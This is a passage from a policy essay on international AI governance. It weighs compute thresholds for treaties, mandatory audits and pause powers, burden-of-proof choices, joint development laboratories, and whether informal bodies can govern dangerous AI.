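| Bilge | 10²³ | 7 hours |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| President Biden's executive order; a vetoed Californian bill | 10²⁶ | 289 days |

The lowest threshold would require very intrusive inspections. Even a cluster of 100 such chips would reach 10²¹ operations in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary users. A threshold of 10²⁵ would let them concentrate on large data centres, which are much harder to hide, but they would miss any dangerous smaller models.

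Every threshold also becomes outdated. If improved methods let developers reach the same capability with a third as much compute each year as the year before, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years and fall below the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while the researchers Heim and Koessler think it may need changing every couple of months. Governments can hardly negotiate that often. The EU's law delegates revisions to the EU AI Office, and a treaty could similarly authorize a technical body to make them.

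Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some count only the first and largest stage of training, while others add later improvements and the compute a model uses to answer questions. If a treaty counted only the first stage, developers could stay below the threshold by shifting work to later stages.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which crossing the threshold would trigger mandatory audits. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and its internal risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order the developer to pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments would give up the final say over whether a company in their territory may continue, a much greater loss of sovereignty than they have accepted in any existing AI arrangement.

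Before the present network of institutes could take on this role, governments would have to give the institutes legal access to models and make orders to pause enforceable in national law. The network would also need a voting rule. If it decided by consensus, the developer's home country could block a pause through its own institute, while under majority voting, foreign institutes could stop the most valuable projects in the United States or China.

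The power to pause also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, assumes that policymakers will need evidence of danger before they intervene. He suggests designing tests that would convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. If the evidence is unclear, a project would stop under Miotti and Wasil's approach but continue under Righetti's. Evidence will often be unclear because the science of testing is still immature, so this choice could matter more than where the threshold is set.

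A few proposals would delegate AI development itself to an international body. Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to build models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and would forbid anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil propose a multinational consortium to build models above 10²⁴. This would simplify inspections, since any other project of that size would be a violation. But states would have to trust a single institution with the most powerful technology in the field and agree on who controls it, which would be harder to negotiate than inspections.

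### Is an informal body enough for dangerous AI?

The strongest reason to delegate powers is that cheating is advantageous and hard to detect. A government that secretly continues a dangerous project while others hold back could gain a large military or economic lead. As the earlier example of mutual restraint showed, governments keep an informal promise despite this temptation only if others would discover cheating quickly enough. Independent inspectors, like those who check nuclear material, could give all members the same evidence about compliance.

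The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. A developer could complete the 29-day training run in the example between two annual meetings. An institution with standing authority could order a pause as soon as its auditors found a serious risk, but an informal group would have to convene its members and then persuade the government concerned to act, by which time the developer might have finished.

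Scholefield and colleagues add that competition between countries can lead them to neglect safety, and that AI chips come from a global supply chain that no country can monitor alone. They report that many researchers consider existing voluntary commitments inadequate, since advanced AI receives less oversight than other high-risk industries. These are good reasons for international cooperation, but not all of them require a powerful organization. For example, chip-exporting countries could share sales records informally. Delegation is most clearly needed when someone has to enter a data centre or examine a model against the owner's wishes.

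Governments are far from agreeing to delegate powers over AI to an international body. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails a year later. China has been much more welcoming to international organizations, but the one it created promises not to constrain its members unnecessarily.

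Other leaders put more weight on who takes part. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily*, complained that governance was fragmented and lagging behind the technology, with developing countries severely under-represented. Canada's AI minister has discussed an international safety organization with his G7 counterparts. All of them want stronger institutions, but a body that gives every country a voice would need very different rules from one that can stop a dangerous project quickly.

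The lack of consensus is a good reason not to expect a strong treaty soon, but it does not show that informal bodies can govern AI adequately. Erdélyi and Goldsmith made the same distinction in 2020, when they recommended starting informally but accepted that AI would probably need powerful oversight in the long run.

A second reply is that governments would be writing rules too early. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and evaluators cannot yet certify that a model is safe. A treaty that fixed today's thresholds and tests could burden harmless projects while missing dangerous ones, and might be hard to amend. This is a good argument against putting detailed rules in the treaty itself, but a weaker one against a treaty that lets a technical body update them. Governments would, however, have to trust that body with more discretion.

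Supporters of informal bodies also see them as first steps toward formal ones, because governments can learn about the technology, develop common methods and build trust before they accept obligations. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the change from the GATT to the World Trade Organization. But most informal bodies never become formal, and those that acquire both a treaty and a secretariat take more than 20 years on average. Countries that fear dangerous AI within a few years cannot count on this happening in time.

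An informal body can even hinder stronger rules. Governments that dislike such rules can point to an existing process as proof that they are already acting, and officials may spend their time running several overlapping groups. The French G7 chair's proposal in October 2026 to build on existing work may be sensible, since the Hiroshima reporting process already has staff and participants. But it could also give governments a reason to keep improving voluntary reports and never seek the power to check them.

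Governments could avoid some of this delay by delegating in stages. Scholefield and colleagues favour combining measures that are ready now with a structure that can change as research advances. A first treaty might require developers to report large training runs and let outside auditors confirm the amount of compute and the security of the model. Governments could delegate the power to stop a project later, once evaluators had better tests. Even the first stage would require the United States and China to let outsiders into some of their most sensitive data centres, a much larger concession than the incident channel they agreed on in September.
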